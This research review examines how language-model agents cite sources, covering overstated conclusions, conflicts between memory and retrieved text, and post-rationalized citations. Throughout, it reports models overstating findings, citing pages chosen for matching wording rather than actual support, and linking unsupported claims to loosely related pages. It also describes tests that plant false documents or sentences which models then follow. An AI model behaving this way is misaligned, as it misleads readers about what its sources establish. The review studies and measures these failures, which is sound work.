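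Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, although it seemed to help Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But in the experiment by Singha Roy and colleagues, models overstated less when told to state the conditions of each result. Asking a model to keep particular details may work better than asking for accuracy in general, though the experiments used different models and measures.

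*Generics in science communication* (2026) proposes one reason for the overstatement. Models gave broad scientific conclusions higher ratings than both laypeople and experts did, so they may treat such statements as more credible than people do. The study did not test whether this causes models to write them.

Newer models can also exaggerate how much of a question a paper answers. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked GPT-6 and Claude 5-series models whether earlier work had already answered 40 research questions from newly accepted papers. For example, GPT-6 Sol described one question about predicting people's privacy choices as substantially studied, but the paper it cited had tested other privacy settings and used much more information about each person.

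The models made 43 claims that a cited paper answered the question or differed from it in only one important way, and 34 of these claims were wrong. When the models checked the papers one at a time, they rejected 31 of the 34 wrong claims. In a larger set of constructed questions, they rejected 120 of 138 wrong claims and kept 230 of 245 correct ones. The models could therefore usually recognize an overstatement they had made in a longer answer.

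When all models received the same list of papers, 26 of 38 such claims were still wrong. But the lists had only abstracts, while the separate checks nearly always included the full text, so better access to the papers may explain part of the improvement. GPT-6 Astra, one of the models tested, also graded the claims. Without Astra's own answers, the models still rejected 25 of 28 wrong claims about the newly accepted papers.

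### Testing length separately

More documents usually mean more text, so errors that seem to come from combining sources might come from the longer input. In *More Documents, Same Length*, Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of document count from that of input length, using questions that require facts from two to four Wikipedia passages. They started with 20 passages per question and removed some of the unnecessary ones. They kept the length constant by extending each remaining passage with more text from its own Wikipedia page, and kept the necessary facts in similar positions.

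Most models scored 5 to 10% higher with fewer documents, although Qwen2 was largely unaffected. Length can't explain this difference. But when the unnecessary passages were random instead of related to the question, the large models did better with more documents. The number of documents therefore matters less than whether they resemble the documents that contain the answer.

The extra text may also have helped in the conditions with fewer documents, since some of it came from the same pages as the answers. A lower score doesn't show that a model merged two sources, because the model may have missed a fact instead. The experiment used 2024 models and short answers.

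Other evidence also suggests that merging errors don't require a long input. The biographies contained errors even when the input was 500 words, and Belem and colleagues saw little change in the hallucination rate when they increased the input from about 1,500 to 7,500 words. In the agent traces, the same model made more errors when it combined pages than when it summarized one, though those tasks differed in other ways.

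### Claims that rest on two sources

A judge that reads one source at a time rejects both citations for a correct sentence that combines two studies, as in the earlier cycling example. Liu and colleagues avoided this by also asking annotators whether the cited sources, merged into one web page, would fully support the statement. Zhu and colleagues, who trained the Dr.Credit agent, likewise told their judge to consider all the cited sources together.

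Splitting a sentence into smaller claims also helps, but it changes the score. In *WiCE* (2023), a set of Wikipedia claims with an average of three parts each, the cited evidence supported about 56% of the parts but only 33% of the whole claims. The judge also has to work out which link belongs to which part. In *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro put all the citations at the end in 15 of the 21 sentences where it gave several.

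Pooling the sources creates the opposite problem, because a judge may accept a false sentence if each of its parts appears in at least one source. The table shows three possible checks applied to the walking studies, with both sources cited each time.

| Check | "A trial of 120 adults found an 8-point drop, and a survey of 45,000 found a 2-point difference" (correct) | "A study of 45,000 adults found an 8-point drop" (false) |
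|---|---|---|
| Each source alone must support the whole sentence | Fails | Fails |
| The sources together must contain every fact | Passes | Passes |
| Facts about one study must also come from that study | Passes | Fails |

Only the last check judges both sentences correctly. It applies the grouping that Chiang and Lee used for biographies. This grouping is hard to automate. Their automatic version gave Llama 2 13B a grouped score of 86.4%, compared with 78.4% from human annotators, so it missed many of the mixed-up facts. For research papers, the judge would also need information on which publications report the same study. A sentence can correctly take STRIVE's sample size from the main report and a result from the later analysis. A judge that treated the two papers as separate studies would wrongly reject that sentence.

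## Experiments on memory against retrieved text

When a model's memory disagrees with a document in its context, the model may repeat either. In the Port Ansel example, it could write the 31 percent it learned in training or the 38 percent on the survey page. To see which answer a model prefers, researchers first ask a question without any documents, which shows what the model believes. They then add a text with a different answer and ask again. The usual measure is the memorization ratio

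$$M_R = \frac{f_m}{f_m + f_c}$$

where $f_m$ is the number of answers that match the model's memory and $f_c$ the number that match the text. Answers that match neither don't count, so a model can have a low ratio and still often be wrong.

Some experimenters report that models often ignore retrieved text, while others report that models nearly always follow it. Much of the difference comes from how the experimenters write the text and word the question.

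### Swapped words and fluent passages

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021), Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues took passages that answered a question and replaced the answer wherever it appeared. In one altered passage, the United States declares war on Taiwan in April 1917. When asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany.

The main models were versions of T5, an early Google language model, trained to answer questions from a passage. The model trained on Natural Questions (questions people typed into Google) gave the original answer instead of the one swapped into the passage up to 20% of the time, and the model trained on questions about news articles did so up to 75% of the time. Both did this most on questions from their own training data, so "memory" here partly means having practised the same question with the old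 answer. The swaps also damaged some passages, since people could find the right answer in 91% of the original passages but only 82% of the altered ones.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that models can tell when words in a passage have been swapped. One of their altered sentences called London the capital of the USA and the home of the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT still answered Washington, D.C. They therefore asked eight models for an answer with some background on it, then had ChatGPT write a new passage from scratch supporting a different answer. A separate program checked that each text supported its answer. To check that a model's answer was stable, they showed the model its own background text and dropped the question if the answer changed, which happened in 2 to 17% of cases in one of their two question sets. Finally, the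 model chose between its own answer, the new one and "uncertain".

The models mostly answered from memory when the researchers swapped words, but they readily accepted a fluent passage. When given one passage for each answer, they strongly favoured the one that agreed with their memory.

In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) summarizes the disagreement as a 49-point gap between Longpre's models, which kept to memory in about 47% of cases, and Xie's, which followed a single fluent passage in about 96%. But this subtracts a rate of keeping to memory from a rate of following the text. If every answer had matched one or the other, Longpre's models would have followed the text 53% of the time, and the gap would be 43 points. Many of their answers matched neither, so the real gap is probably wider. The 47% figure also doesn't show the large difference between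 the two training sets.

The two studies used very different models, but Xie and colleagues tried both kinds of text on the same models, so the text itself matters. It's less certain that fluency is the reason, because their fluent passages also argue for the new answer. For example, one passage supports the claim that Néma is the capital of the Kingdom of France by citing an official government website and a royal palace.

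*Memory vs. Context?*, a September 2026 replication by Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, separates some of these effects. It tested 31 open models on prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about Poland's capital. Replacing the bare sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens made every model follow the text more often, by a median of 19 percentage points. In Pythia, an older model family, adding unrelated prose had a similar effect, so the passage's argument may not have mattered there. In the newer families, it often had the opposite effect, which makes the passage's content a more likely explanation.

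Most web pages are fluent, so an agent that reads a single page will probably follow it even if its memory disagrees. But agents usually read several pages, and any that are out of date may repeat what the model learned in training, as in Xie's test, where one passage supported the model's memory and another contradicted it. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) describes similar results by Kortukov and colleagues, who used real documents. Models updated their answers more reliably than artificial tests had suggested, but they were more likely to keep a wrong answer if it appeared anywhere in the context.

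Changing all the evidence doesn't completely remove the effect of memory. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) tested a model that reads many passages at once. Memorization remained at 2 to 15% after the researchers changed the answer in every passage, and the model favoured the original answer when they changed only some passages.

### The three-regime account

Jeripity Venkata proposes that earlier experimenters unknowingly studied three different situations, which he calls regimes. If a model sees one document and its own answer hasn't come up, the document's quality should determine whether the model follows it. If its own answer has also come up, the choice between them should depend on how well the model knows the fact. If the instructions name the source to trust, they should override both document quality and the model's knowledge.

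He tested this on the five models in the table below, with 450 questions, mostly about films and books. He used Wikipedia page views to sort the questions by whether their subjects were little-known, middling or well-known. The false document was always a single sentence, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter" (the film's director was Gus Trikonis). In one condition, the model saw only this sentence and the question. In another, the model first answered the question, and he then told it that a new source disagreed. In a third test, with 100 of the questions, he instructed the model to use either only the document or only its own knowledge.

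| Share of answers that follow the false sentence | Sentence alone | After the model's own answer, little-known subjects | After the model's own answer, well-known subjects | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 95% | 72% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 95% | 71% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 95% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 64% | 43% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 85% | 54% | 51% |

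When told to use only the document, all five models followed the false sentence in nearly every case. The instructions therefore affected the three closed models most, but they also had a large effect on Llama.

The experiment gives less support to the rest of the account. It never varies the quality of the document, so the explanation for Longpre and Xie's conflicting results still depends on comparing their studies, as Jeripity Venkata acknowledges. His results also complicate that explanation, because one sentence without any argument was enough to change the answers of Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini nearly every time. Newer chat models may simply follow whatever the user supplies.

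The test also included questions that the models couldn't answer from memory. Without a document, they answered only 40 to 62% of the questions correctly. When a model followed the false sentence on a question it couldn't answer, the sentence may have overridden only a guess. This could explain part of the difference between little-known and well-known subjects. The plausibility of the false answers could also explain part of it. Llama, for example, rejected the claim that an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE was the father of the American senator Rand Paul.

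The second condition changes two things at once, because the model has already given an answer and the prompt announces a disagreement. When a single message reminded GPT-5.5 of its earlier answer without mentioning a new source, the model followed the false sentence 98% of the time, whether or not the subject was well known. Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to the model having given the answer itself in the conversation, but the announced disagreement may have made it more suspicious.

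DeepSeek's low figures also need careful interpretation, because the model named neither candidate in a quarter of its answers after committing itself, and so kept to memory in only about a fifth of cases. The paper gives two figures for how often GPT-5.5 followed the sentence on well-known subjects, 71.0% in a table and 94.6% in the discussion. The 94.6% is probably a mistake, since the table gives that figure for little-known subjects.

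### How the task changes the outcome

Sun and colleagues had already varied the task in more detail. They looked for questions that a model answered consistently across several wordings, and checked that it rejected the alternative answer. They then paired each question with a passage that agreed with the model's answer, a plausible one that disagreed, or an absurd one that disagreed. For example, a model might answer that a boulder from an asteroid impact made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. The plausible passage would attribute the grooves to Mars's gravity, and the absurd one would date them to a dance party.

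They tested GPT-5.2 and five smaller open models on five tasks:

- copy a sentence from the passage that answers the question;
- answer from the passage alone;
- answer from memory alone, with the passage as a distraction;
- give both the remembered answer and the one in the passage;
- answer from two passages that disagree, with no instruction about which to trust.

Conflict between a passage and the model's memory hardly affected copying, but it lowered scores on the other tasks, even when the instructions were explicit. When told to answer from the passage alone, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with passages that matched its memory. When told to answer from memory, it scored 89.2% with a matching passage, 71.8% with an absurd one and 33.7% with a plausible one that contradicted its memory. The plausible passage therefore changed its answer in most cases.

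This seems to contradict the regimes experiment, in which GPT-5.5 almost always kept to its own knowledge when told to. But the instructions in that experiment included a warning that the document might contain errors, and the document was one unsupported sentence. Sun and colleagues also used questions with more than one acceptable answer, so a model could reasonably change its answer after reading a plausible passage. They report that stronger instructions changed the scores but not the order of the three kinds of passage.

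The wording of a prompt can affect whether a model answers from memory as much as an explicit instruction can. When Fouilhé and colleagues changed only the wording of a request for a capital, the rate at which a model gave the remembered city shifted by up to 95 percentage points. The largest shift was in Qwen3-14B, between a plain question and a prompt that began "Of course, the capital of". Writing agents usually get much less specific requests, such as for a thorough report with sources, so neither extreme is a good guide to how often an agent writes from memory.

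The task with two passages is the closest to writing a report. The right answer was to set out both views, and the models scored between 41 and 67 out of 100. When the researchers repeated a passage in this task and the one that asked for both answers, the remaining errors favoured whichever answer appeared more often. An agent faces much the same situation when it finds an outdated figure on five websites and the current one on a single page.

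### Memory in longer contexts

Agents also differ from the models in these tests in how much they read. In the study mentioned earlier, Fu and colleagues tested whether a longer input makes models depend more on memory. They collected 300 questions for each of two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, keeping only questions to which the model always gave the same answer. They paired each question with a text that either agreed with this answer or gave a different one, then surrounded the text with increasing amounts of irrelevant material. The models could use at most 32 tokens to answer.

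Both models did better when the text matched their memory. For Llama, the difference grew with input length and reached about 10 percentage points. When the text gave a different answer from their memory, both models answered from memory more often as the input got longer.

The texts don't always contradict the model, though. The questions come from a collection about people and things that share a name. When asked for Wang Nan's occupation, Mistral answers that she is a table tennis player, which is true of the Olympic champion. The "contrary" text is also true, but it is about a male speed skater with the same name. A model that answers "table tennis player" may have ignored the text, or it may have interpreted the question as being about the more famous person. That interpretation is more reasonable when thousands of words of other material surround the text about the speed skater. The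 researchers also counted only answers that matched one of the two candidates.

The effect of length also varies between models. Fouilhé and colleagues put unrelated prose between the false statement and the question. In the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, 128 tokens of prose raised the share of answers that followed the statement from 29% to 93%. In some other models it lowered that share, by up to 28 percentage points in Qwen3 models and 39 in Ministral models. These results show that extra text doesn't always push a model towards its memory, but the inputs were much shorter than an agent's context, and large current models would need to be tested separately.

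### Reading the layers

A model computes its next word in layers, each of which revises a long list of numbers that represents the text so far. Normally only the last layer's list becomes a prediction. With a technique called the logit lens, researchers also convert the lists from earlier layers into words, as if the model had stopped there, and track how the score of each possible answer changes from layer to layer.

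Walters and colleagues used this technique to study why models sometimes give an outdated answer even when the prompt includes a page with the current one. They chose footballers and basketball players who had changed clubs and wrote two prompts about each. Both prompts opened with a short fact sheet that listed the old club, and one also included the player's current Wikipedia page. For Anthony Gordon, the fact sheet listed Newcastle United and the Wikipedia page listed Barcelona.

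In Qwen3-8B, the new club came to score higher than the old club in the upper layers, whether the final answer was right or wrong. It stayed ahead when the model answered correctly, but the old club overtook it in the last few layers when the model failed. Even in the failures, the page raised the new club's score by 3.4 points on average, compared with 9.5 in the successes. It lowered the old club's score by only 2.4 points, compared with 7.4. The same late reversal occurred in gpt-oss-20b. In Gemma 4 31B, the old club scored higher from the start, and the page hardly reduced its score.

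The test can't show that memory overrides the page at the last moment, because the old club is also written in the prompt. A model that answers "Newcastle United" may have copied it from the fact sheet. The experiment therefore shows which of two conflicting statements in the context the model follows, one of which may agree with its memory. The results also rest on few failures (13 in Qwen3-8B, 34 in gpt-oss-20b and 9 in Gemma).

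A readout also can't establish a cause. The old club's score rose late, but a process elsewhere in the model may have already settled the answer, with the late rise as a by-product. To test for a cause, researchers would have to copy the numbers from a successful run into a failed one, layer by layer, and see when the answer changes. Walters and colleagues acknowledge that they did not do this. The conversion is also imperfect, as the readout near the end of the network agreed with the model's actual answer about 85% of the time.

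Other experiments have intervened in models directly. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) reports that the parts of a model that compute attention can promote the remembered answer and the retrieved one at the same time. By adjusting those parts while the model was running, the researchers could steer it towards either answer. This is stronger evidence about what controls the choice, but it doesn't show that the same parts cause errors in reports.

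### When no source has the answer

Nearly all these experiments ask for a name or a choice between a few options, and the text contradicts the model's memory. A report writer more often has sources that don't mention the point. For example, the Port Ansel page gives two percentages but not the cost of the water-saving campaign, which the user also wants to know. If the model supplies a figure from memory, no source contradicts it. Even a model that follows every document that contradicts its memory could therefore write much of a report from memory, and the 99% in the regimes table doesn't rule that out.

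Some data give indirect evidence of what models do when no document covers the question. When Xie and colleagues asked models for answers without any documents, GPT-4 answered 51% of one question set correctly and 49% incorrectly, and declined only 0.5% of the time. ChatGPT declined 11% of the time. These models are old, and the researchers asked for an answer with background, which encourages guessing. Belem and colleagues found that models often summarized a subtopic that none of their documents discussed.

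Fu and colleagues also gave models entirely irrelevant text with questions they could answer from memory. The longer the text, the more often the models ignored it and gave the remembered answer. However, Jeripity Venkata cites work by Cheng and colleagues in which an irrelevant passage led models to disregard a known answer in more than 60% of cases. The results may differ because of the models, the length of the text or the prompts. Fu and colleagues also found a possible trade-off, in which a method that helped the models find facts in long texts made them take wrong answers from irrelevant ones.

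Zhu and colleagues tested whole reports by planting one document that supported a false conclusion among the retrieved sources. More than half of the reports endorsed that conclusion, so retrieved text can override a model's memory in long reports too. But the experiment tracked only one conclusion per report, so it doesn't show where the other claims came from.

To find out whether an agent took a claim from a retrieved page or from memory, researchers would have to remove or alter the page and see whether the claim changes. Suppose a report cites a survey page for a figure of 38 percent. If researchers remove the page and the report still gives 38 percent, the agent didn't need the page, but it may still have used it when it was available. If they change the figure on the page to 47 percent and the report then gives 47 percent, the agent did use the page.

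| What the report gives | Survey page removed | Survey page changed to 47 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 38 percent | Another page or memory can supply the figure | The figure came from another page or memory |
| 47 percent | Another source or a guess supplied it | The agent used the altered page |
| No figure | The claim probably depended on the page | The agent may have noticed a conflict, or left the point out by chance |

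Each cell depends on the researchers knowing what else the agent read. They would have to alter every page with the figure, or the agent could take the original figure from an unaltered page. They would also have to change it everywhere it appears on a page, including any tables, because a clumsy edit could make the model rely less on the page, as the word swaps seem to have done. An agent that can't find a page may also search again and find a replacement.

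Reports also vary from run to run, so the comparison needs more than one pair. If the claim appears in 80% of reports with the page and 20% without it, the page made the difference in roughly three quarters of the reports that had both the page and the claim. It may have contributed to more of them, since the agent could have used the page even when it would have made the claim anyway. The test also requires facts that the model might know. An invented town can help explain the method, but it won't work for this test because the model can't remember anything about it.

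### True claims without support

A claim from memory can be true and still be unsupported, because the model didn't take it from the page the report cites. Readers who follow the link can't tell such a claim from a wrong one. Without documents, GPT-5.5 answered 62% of Jeripity Venkata's questions correctly. That is good for rather obscure subjects, but an agent that filled its gaps at that rate would get more than a third of those statements wrong. Even a correct answer doesn't show that the model knew it. Without search, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the current value for 24 of 103 questions about facts that had changed after its training, so it must have inferred or guessed these.

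Using a model as a judge can make it even harder to separate memory from retrieved text, because the judge also has a memory. Sun and colleagues used GPT-4o to decide whether answers matched a reference answer. In one case, the reference said only that people can treat a toothache at home. The answer agreed but repeated absurd advice from its passage, including putting motor oil on the tooth, and GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous. Over 50 such decisions, GPT-4o's agreement with people had a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.90 between people. The same tendency could make a judge accept a true claim that matches its memory but isn't on the cited page. Audits that rely on model judges would then miss some of the claims that agents write from memory, especially well-known ones.

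## Experiments on how citations are attached

If a model writes a claim from memory and the report still links it to a page, the link must have come after the claim. This can happen in two ways. Some systems add citations to a finished draft in a separate step. In others, the model writes each citation along with its sentence, but may pick a passage only because it resembles what the model was already going to write, which is called post-rationalization.

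### Systems with a separate citation step

Anthropic says the separate citation agent in its research system ensures that all claims are properly attributed, but gives no accuracy figures. The software company Symbolica publishes example code for a similar system, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the lead researcher and GPT-4.1 as the citation agent. Symbolica instructs GPT-4.1 to load the search results and add their URLs to claims in the report. GPT-4.1 can look for a result that matches a sentence, but it can't see which result, if any, Opus used.

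Wallat and colleagues consider such citations unfaithful by design, because the sentence and the link come from separate processes. The link can still be right, for example if the agent took the 38 percent from the Port Ansel survey page and the citation agent then finds the same page.

A late citation step also has an advantage, because links already in a draft can disappear when the agent revises it. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, 68% of the reports that the agent Sonar DR rewrote after reflecting on its draft had no citations. When the researchers asked for format changes, 21% had none. A citation step after the last revision would put links back, although it would have to find the sources again.

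Another solution is to keep each link with its evidence from the start. The reader agents in *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* pass on excerpts already tied to their source documents, so the writer only has to preserve the links. However, the orchestrators that Hirsch and colleagues traced often failed to preserve such links.

*C²-Cite* (2026) describes methods that trace the sources of a finished answer through the model's internal signals, such as its attention patterns. These methods require no special training but need extra computation. But *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that attention can't reveal post-rationalization. A model attends to a passage even when it only scans it for matching words, so the signal looks much the same whether or not the passage shaped the answer.

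### Searching for support after writing

*RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) tested late citation with a system that looks for evidence only after a model has written a text without any search. Google's model PaLM first writes questions that cover the claims in the text. The system searches the web with each question, retrieves five pages and keeps the most relevant excerpt of up to four sentences. PaLM then decides whether the excerpt and the text give the same answer to the question, and edits the text if they don't. Finally, the system selects at most five excerpts as the sources for the whole text.

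Human annotators judged what share of the sentences these sources fully supported, before and after the edits.

| Text | Supported before editing | Supported after editing |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM's answers to factual questions | 35.4% | 43.4% |
| PaLM's step-by-step reasoning | 24.5% | 31.5% |
| Conversational answers by LaMDA, another Google model | 13.2% | 28.3% |

The first column shows what happens when a system adds sources without changing the text. Between 65 and 87% of the sentences lacked full support, even though the system could search the whole web. Some of these sentences didn't need a source. For example, web pages rarely state that video games require electricity, because it is obvious. The models are also old and wrote entirely from memory. A research agent drafts from notes on pages it has found, so a citation step after drafting should find support for much more of its text.

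The way a system searches for support can also bias what it finds. One test sentence said that California produces the most peaches of any state. When Gao and colleagues used the sentence itself as the search query, they found an article that supported it. When they searched for "Which state produces the most peaches?", they found a newer article saying that South Carolina had overtaken California. A citation step that searches with the finished sentence could therefore find a supporting source for an outdated claim, and the claim would pass a citation check.

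Searching with sentences rather than questions found more agreement with PaLM's factual answers at first and led to fewer corrections. Before any edits, the automatic support score for the answers was 49.1% with sentences as queries and 45.6% with questions. After the edits, it was 52.1% with sentences and 54.9% with questions. The differences are small, and PaLM's sentences often resembled Wikipedia's, which may have made matching pages easier to find.

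### Citing while writing or afterwards

Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared the two approaches directly. They used Llama 3.1 8B for nearly all the methods and tested them on four datasets:

- ALCE has open questions with short documents as sources.
- LongBench-Cite has questions about long texts.
- REASONS has sentences from scientific papers, with the works they cite.
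- FEVER has short factual claims to verify.

The paper meascures citation correctness against a list of reference citations for each item. The score combines the share of the model's citations that are on the list with the share of the list that the model cites. The paper also reports coverage, defined as the share of reference citations that appear in the response. The fairest comparison is between the two basic methods with retrieval, since both used the same kind of search.

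| | Correctness, citing while writing | Correctness, citing afterwards | Coverage, citing while writing | Coverage, citing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 31.9% | 34.0% | 34.0% | 62.0% |
| LongBench-Cite | 16.7% | 9.3% | 57.7% | 78.0% |
| REASONS | 28.2% | 27.2% | 80.2% | 81.4% |
| FEVER | 76.9% | 67.1% | 70.2% | 75.4% |

Citing afterwards gave higher coverage than citing while writing on all four datasets, but lower correctness on three. The trade-off was larger on FEVER with more elaborate methods. One that cites while writing reached 93.7% correctness but only 27.2% coverage, while one that cites afterwards reached 76.6% correctness and 74.4% coverage. On ALCE, the same cite-afterwards method scored higher on both measures. Saxena and colleagues recommend citing afterwards for most high-stakes uses, and citing while writing where precision matters most.

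The evidence for this recommendation is rather weak. By the paper's definitions, coverage should be almost the same as recall against the reference list, but the late method with 78.0% coverage on LongBench-Cite had a recall of only 8.8%, so coverage must measure something else. A figure label, "entailed coverage", suggests that it may be how much of the text has support, but without a clear definition it is hard to know what citing afterwards improved.

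The methods also differed in more than timing. The elaborate late method retrieves evidence repeatedly and verifies its citations, and this checking may explain its results better than its timing does. On FEVER, the late methods received a fixed statement and only had to find a source for it, while the others had to write the statement too. In the condition without retrieval, the prompt for "citing afterwards" has the model answer and insert citations in a single response, so it doesn't test citing as a separate step. That condition also scored 100% precision and 88.1% correctness on ALCE, far better than the late method with retrieval. This result is hard to believe and contradicts the paper's conclusion that retrieval helped throughout.

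Two human experts rated samples of the output and found that the cited sources backed every claim in 78% of responses with late citations and 69% of the others. These averages pool all the methods and datasets, so they have the same problem. A cleaner experiment would take one finished report based on one set of search results, remove the writer's links, have a second model add its own, and compare the two sets of links. No one seems to have run this test on research agents.

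### The planting probe

If adding irrelevant text to the context doesn't change an answer, it shouldn't change a faithful citation either. Wallat and colleagues use this condition to detect post-rationalization within a single answer. Their planting probe adds a few of the model's own words to a passage otherwise unrelated to the claim. Khan and Bhuyan ran a version of it with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and the Heath Ledger case mentioned earlier shows how it works.

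1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and ends every sentence with one citation. Asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, it named Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, the article about him.
2. A program copies four consecutive words from that sentence, choosing the four with the most letters, and adds them to the end of a passage that the sentence did not cite. In this case it added "Heath Ledger plays the" to passage 4, the plot summary of a Batman cartoon.
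3. The model answers the same question again with the altered passages. The program finds the sentence that most resembles the original one and checks its citation. The model again named Heath Ledger, but now cited passage 4.

Since the article about Ledger was still available, the match in wording was enough to move the citation.

Wallat and colleagues ran the original probe on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to give cited answers. Both teams used questions that people had typed into Google and planted the words in three kinds of passage.

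| Where the words were planted | Command R+ cited the passage | Qwen2.5-7B cited the passage |
|---|---|---|
| A retrieved passage that the model had not cited | 57% | 14.0% |
| A passage that the model had cited for something else | 55% | 13.0% |
| An unrelated passage | 12% | 10.8% |

The often-quoted result that models post-rationalize up to 57% of citations comes from one model, Command R+, on one set of questions, with the kind of passage that produced the highest rate. *The Deterministic Horizon* repeats it as a finding about current systems in general, which the experiment can't support.

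Part of the gap between the two models comes from how the teams counted. Wallat and colleagues counted only the 63 to 70% of runs in which the original statement reappeared. If none of the other runs cited the altered passage for the statement, the 57% would fall to about 36 to 40% of all runs. Khan and Bhuyan counted every run, which is better because the four words reappeared in 60 to 74% of answers in their control runs, where no one had planted them.

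Command R+ also went through several stages. It predicted which passages were relevant, chose which to cite, wrote an answer without citations, and then wrote the answer again with them. Because it had already written the complete answer before it placed any citations, this test partly measures citing afterwards. The early stages may also explain why Command R+ so rarely cited unrelated passages, since it could rule them out before writing. The type of passage made little difference for Qwen, which wrote each sentence and its citation together.

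### What the control changed

A high rate in the probe doesn't show that the planted words caused the citation, because the model might have cited the passage anyway. Khan and Bhuyan therefore ran the same passages without the planted words and subtracted the result:

$$\text{attributable rate} = P(\text{cites passage} \mid \text{words planted}) - P(\text{cites passage} \mid \text{no words planted})$$

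The second term is zero for retrieved passages that the model had not cited, because removing the planted words restores the original input and the researchers set the model to give the same output for the same input. With unrelated passages, the four models they tested cited the passage without planted words in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

The control made a large difference for passages that the answer already cited elsewhere. When any citation of the altered passage in the new answer counted, Qwen's rates on the four datasets were 79 to 90%, but the rate without planted words was 100%. These high rates were an artefact, because Khan and Bhuyan had chosen passages that the answer already cited. When they counted only the citation on the sentence that the planted words came from, the attributable rates were 10.6 to 19.7%. Wallat and colleagues also set out to count only citations for the planted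 statement, so the artefact doesn't necessarily affect their 55%.

For the main version of the probe, with passages that the model had retrieved but not cited, Qwen's attributable rates were:

| Dataset | Source of the passages | Attributable rate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 14.0% (52 of 371) |
| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 9.1% (29 of 319) |
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 14.8% (64 of 433) |
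| RAGTruth | Web pages | 2.9% (25 of 864) |

Khan and Bhuyan summarize the Wikipedia results as roughly one citation in seven, but the three datasets together give 145 of 1,123, or about one in eight. Of the four datasets, RAGTruth is the closest to a research agent's work because it has longer answers and ordinary web text. It also has by far the lowest rate, but the experiment can't show which of these features lowered it.

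The team also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. None was detectably better than the original, and one, R-Search, was 3.0 percentage points worse on RAGTruth. The comparison would probably have detected a change of about 7 points, which is half the rate on Natural Questions, but it could have missed a smaller improvement.

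This test differs a lot from writing a long report. The model had 7 billion parameters, the five passages were only about 100 tokens each, and most answers to the Natural Questions were one sentence long. For 37% of those questions, all five passages came from the same document, which left the model little choice of source. An agent with dozens of pages on one subject sees many more similarly worded passages, so its citations might move more easily. A larger model might also read the passages more carefully, though the result for Command R+ gives little reason to think so.

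Whether a moved citation is a fault is also debatable. The prompt required the model to answer only from the passages, and the cartoon summary did contain the planted words "Heath Ledger plays the", so citing it could be a clumsy way of following the instruction. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this possibility but have not checked a sample by hand to see how often it applies.

The probe also doesn't show that an answer came from memory. Qwen may have taken Ledger's name from the article and then chosen its citation by matching words, in which case the article did contribute to the answer. Similarly, a citation that stays in place doesn't prove that the answer came from the article, since a model that answers from memory may still cite the real article because it matches the answer better than four stray words do. The rates therefore measure how easily shared wording can move a citation, and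 could be higher or lower than the true share of post-rationalized citations.

A more direct test, as described earlier, is to remove the cited document. *The Deterministic Horizon* proposes a score based on this for each document $d$ and claim $c$:

$$\text{CAS}(d, c) = P(c \mid d \text{ present}) - P(c \mid d \text{ removed})$$

The score fails when two documents contain the same fact. Suppose the Port Ansel survey page and a press release both give the 38% figure, and a model states it 90% of the time with either or both documents but 20% of the time with neither. Each document scores zero, although together they raised the probability by 70 percentage points.

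### Does it matter if the page supports the claim?

A correct citation is just as useful to a reader who only wants to check one claim, such as the earlier one about Berlin, even if it is post-rationalized. People also write what they know and look up a reference afterwards.

Wallat and colleagues object that many readers can't check citations so easily. In law and medicine, the documents are complex, and a reader may trust an answer because it seems to come from them. That trust is misplaced if the answer came from the model's memory. In that case, they suggest, the model should cite itself or give no citation. This would help readers judge the model's reasoning, but removing a correct link would make the claim harder to check.

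A stronger reason to worry is that post-rationalization is a weakness in the procedure even when a particular citation is correct, because the citation stays correct only as long as the model's memory and the page agree. Suppose a model learned the 38 percent figure for Port Ansel in training, and the utility later corrects its page to 36 percent. An agent that takes the figure from the page will report 36 percent, but one that writes 38 percent from memory and then links to the page will be wrong, even though its citation would have passed any audit before the correction.

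The comparison with human writers also omits that a careful writer who looks up a reference afterwards reads it and corrects the text if the two disagree. RARR includes such a step, in which PaLM compares each excerpt with the text. Without this step, adding a citation afterwards can't correct a false claim.

### When no passage fits

If none of the retrieved pages supports a claim in the draft, a citation step can leave the claim without a link, change it, delete it or link it to the closest page. Linking to the closest page gives an unsupported claim a real source on the right subject. This could explain why Onweller and colleagues found that most links worked and were on topic but many failed the fact check, although reading only snippets or merging studies could also explain it.

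Suppose a draft has 100 claims, and a citation agent finds the right page for 80 of them but no page supports the other 20. With one link per claim, the two simplest policies compare as follows:

| | Leaves the 20 without a link | Links the 20 to the closest page |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with a link | 80 | 100 |
| Citation recall | 80% | 80% |
| Citation precision | 100% | 80% |

A developer who counts linked claims would prefer the second report, although it supports no more of its claims than the first and has 20 misleading links. Both reports have the same citation recall.

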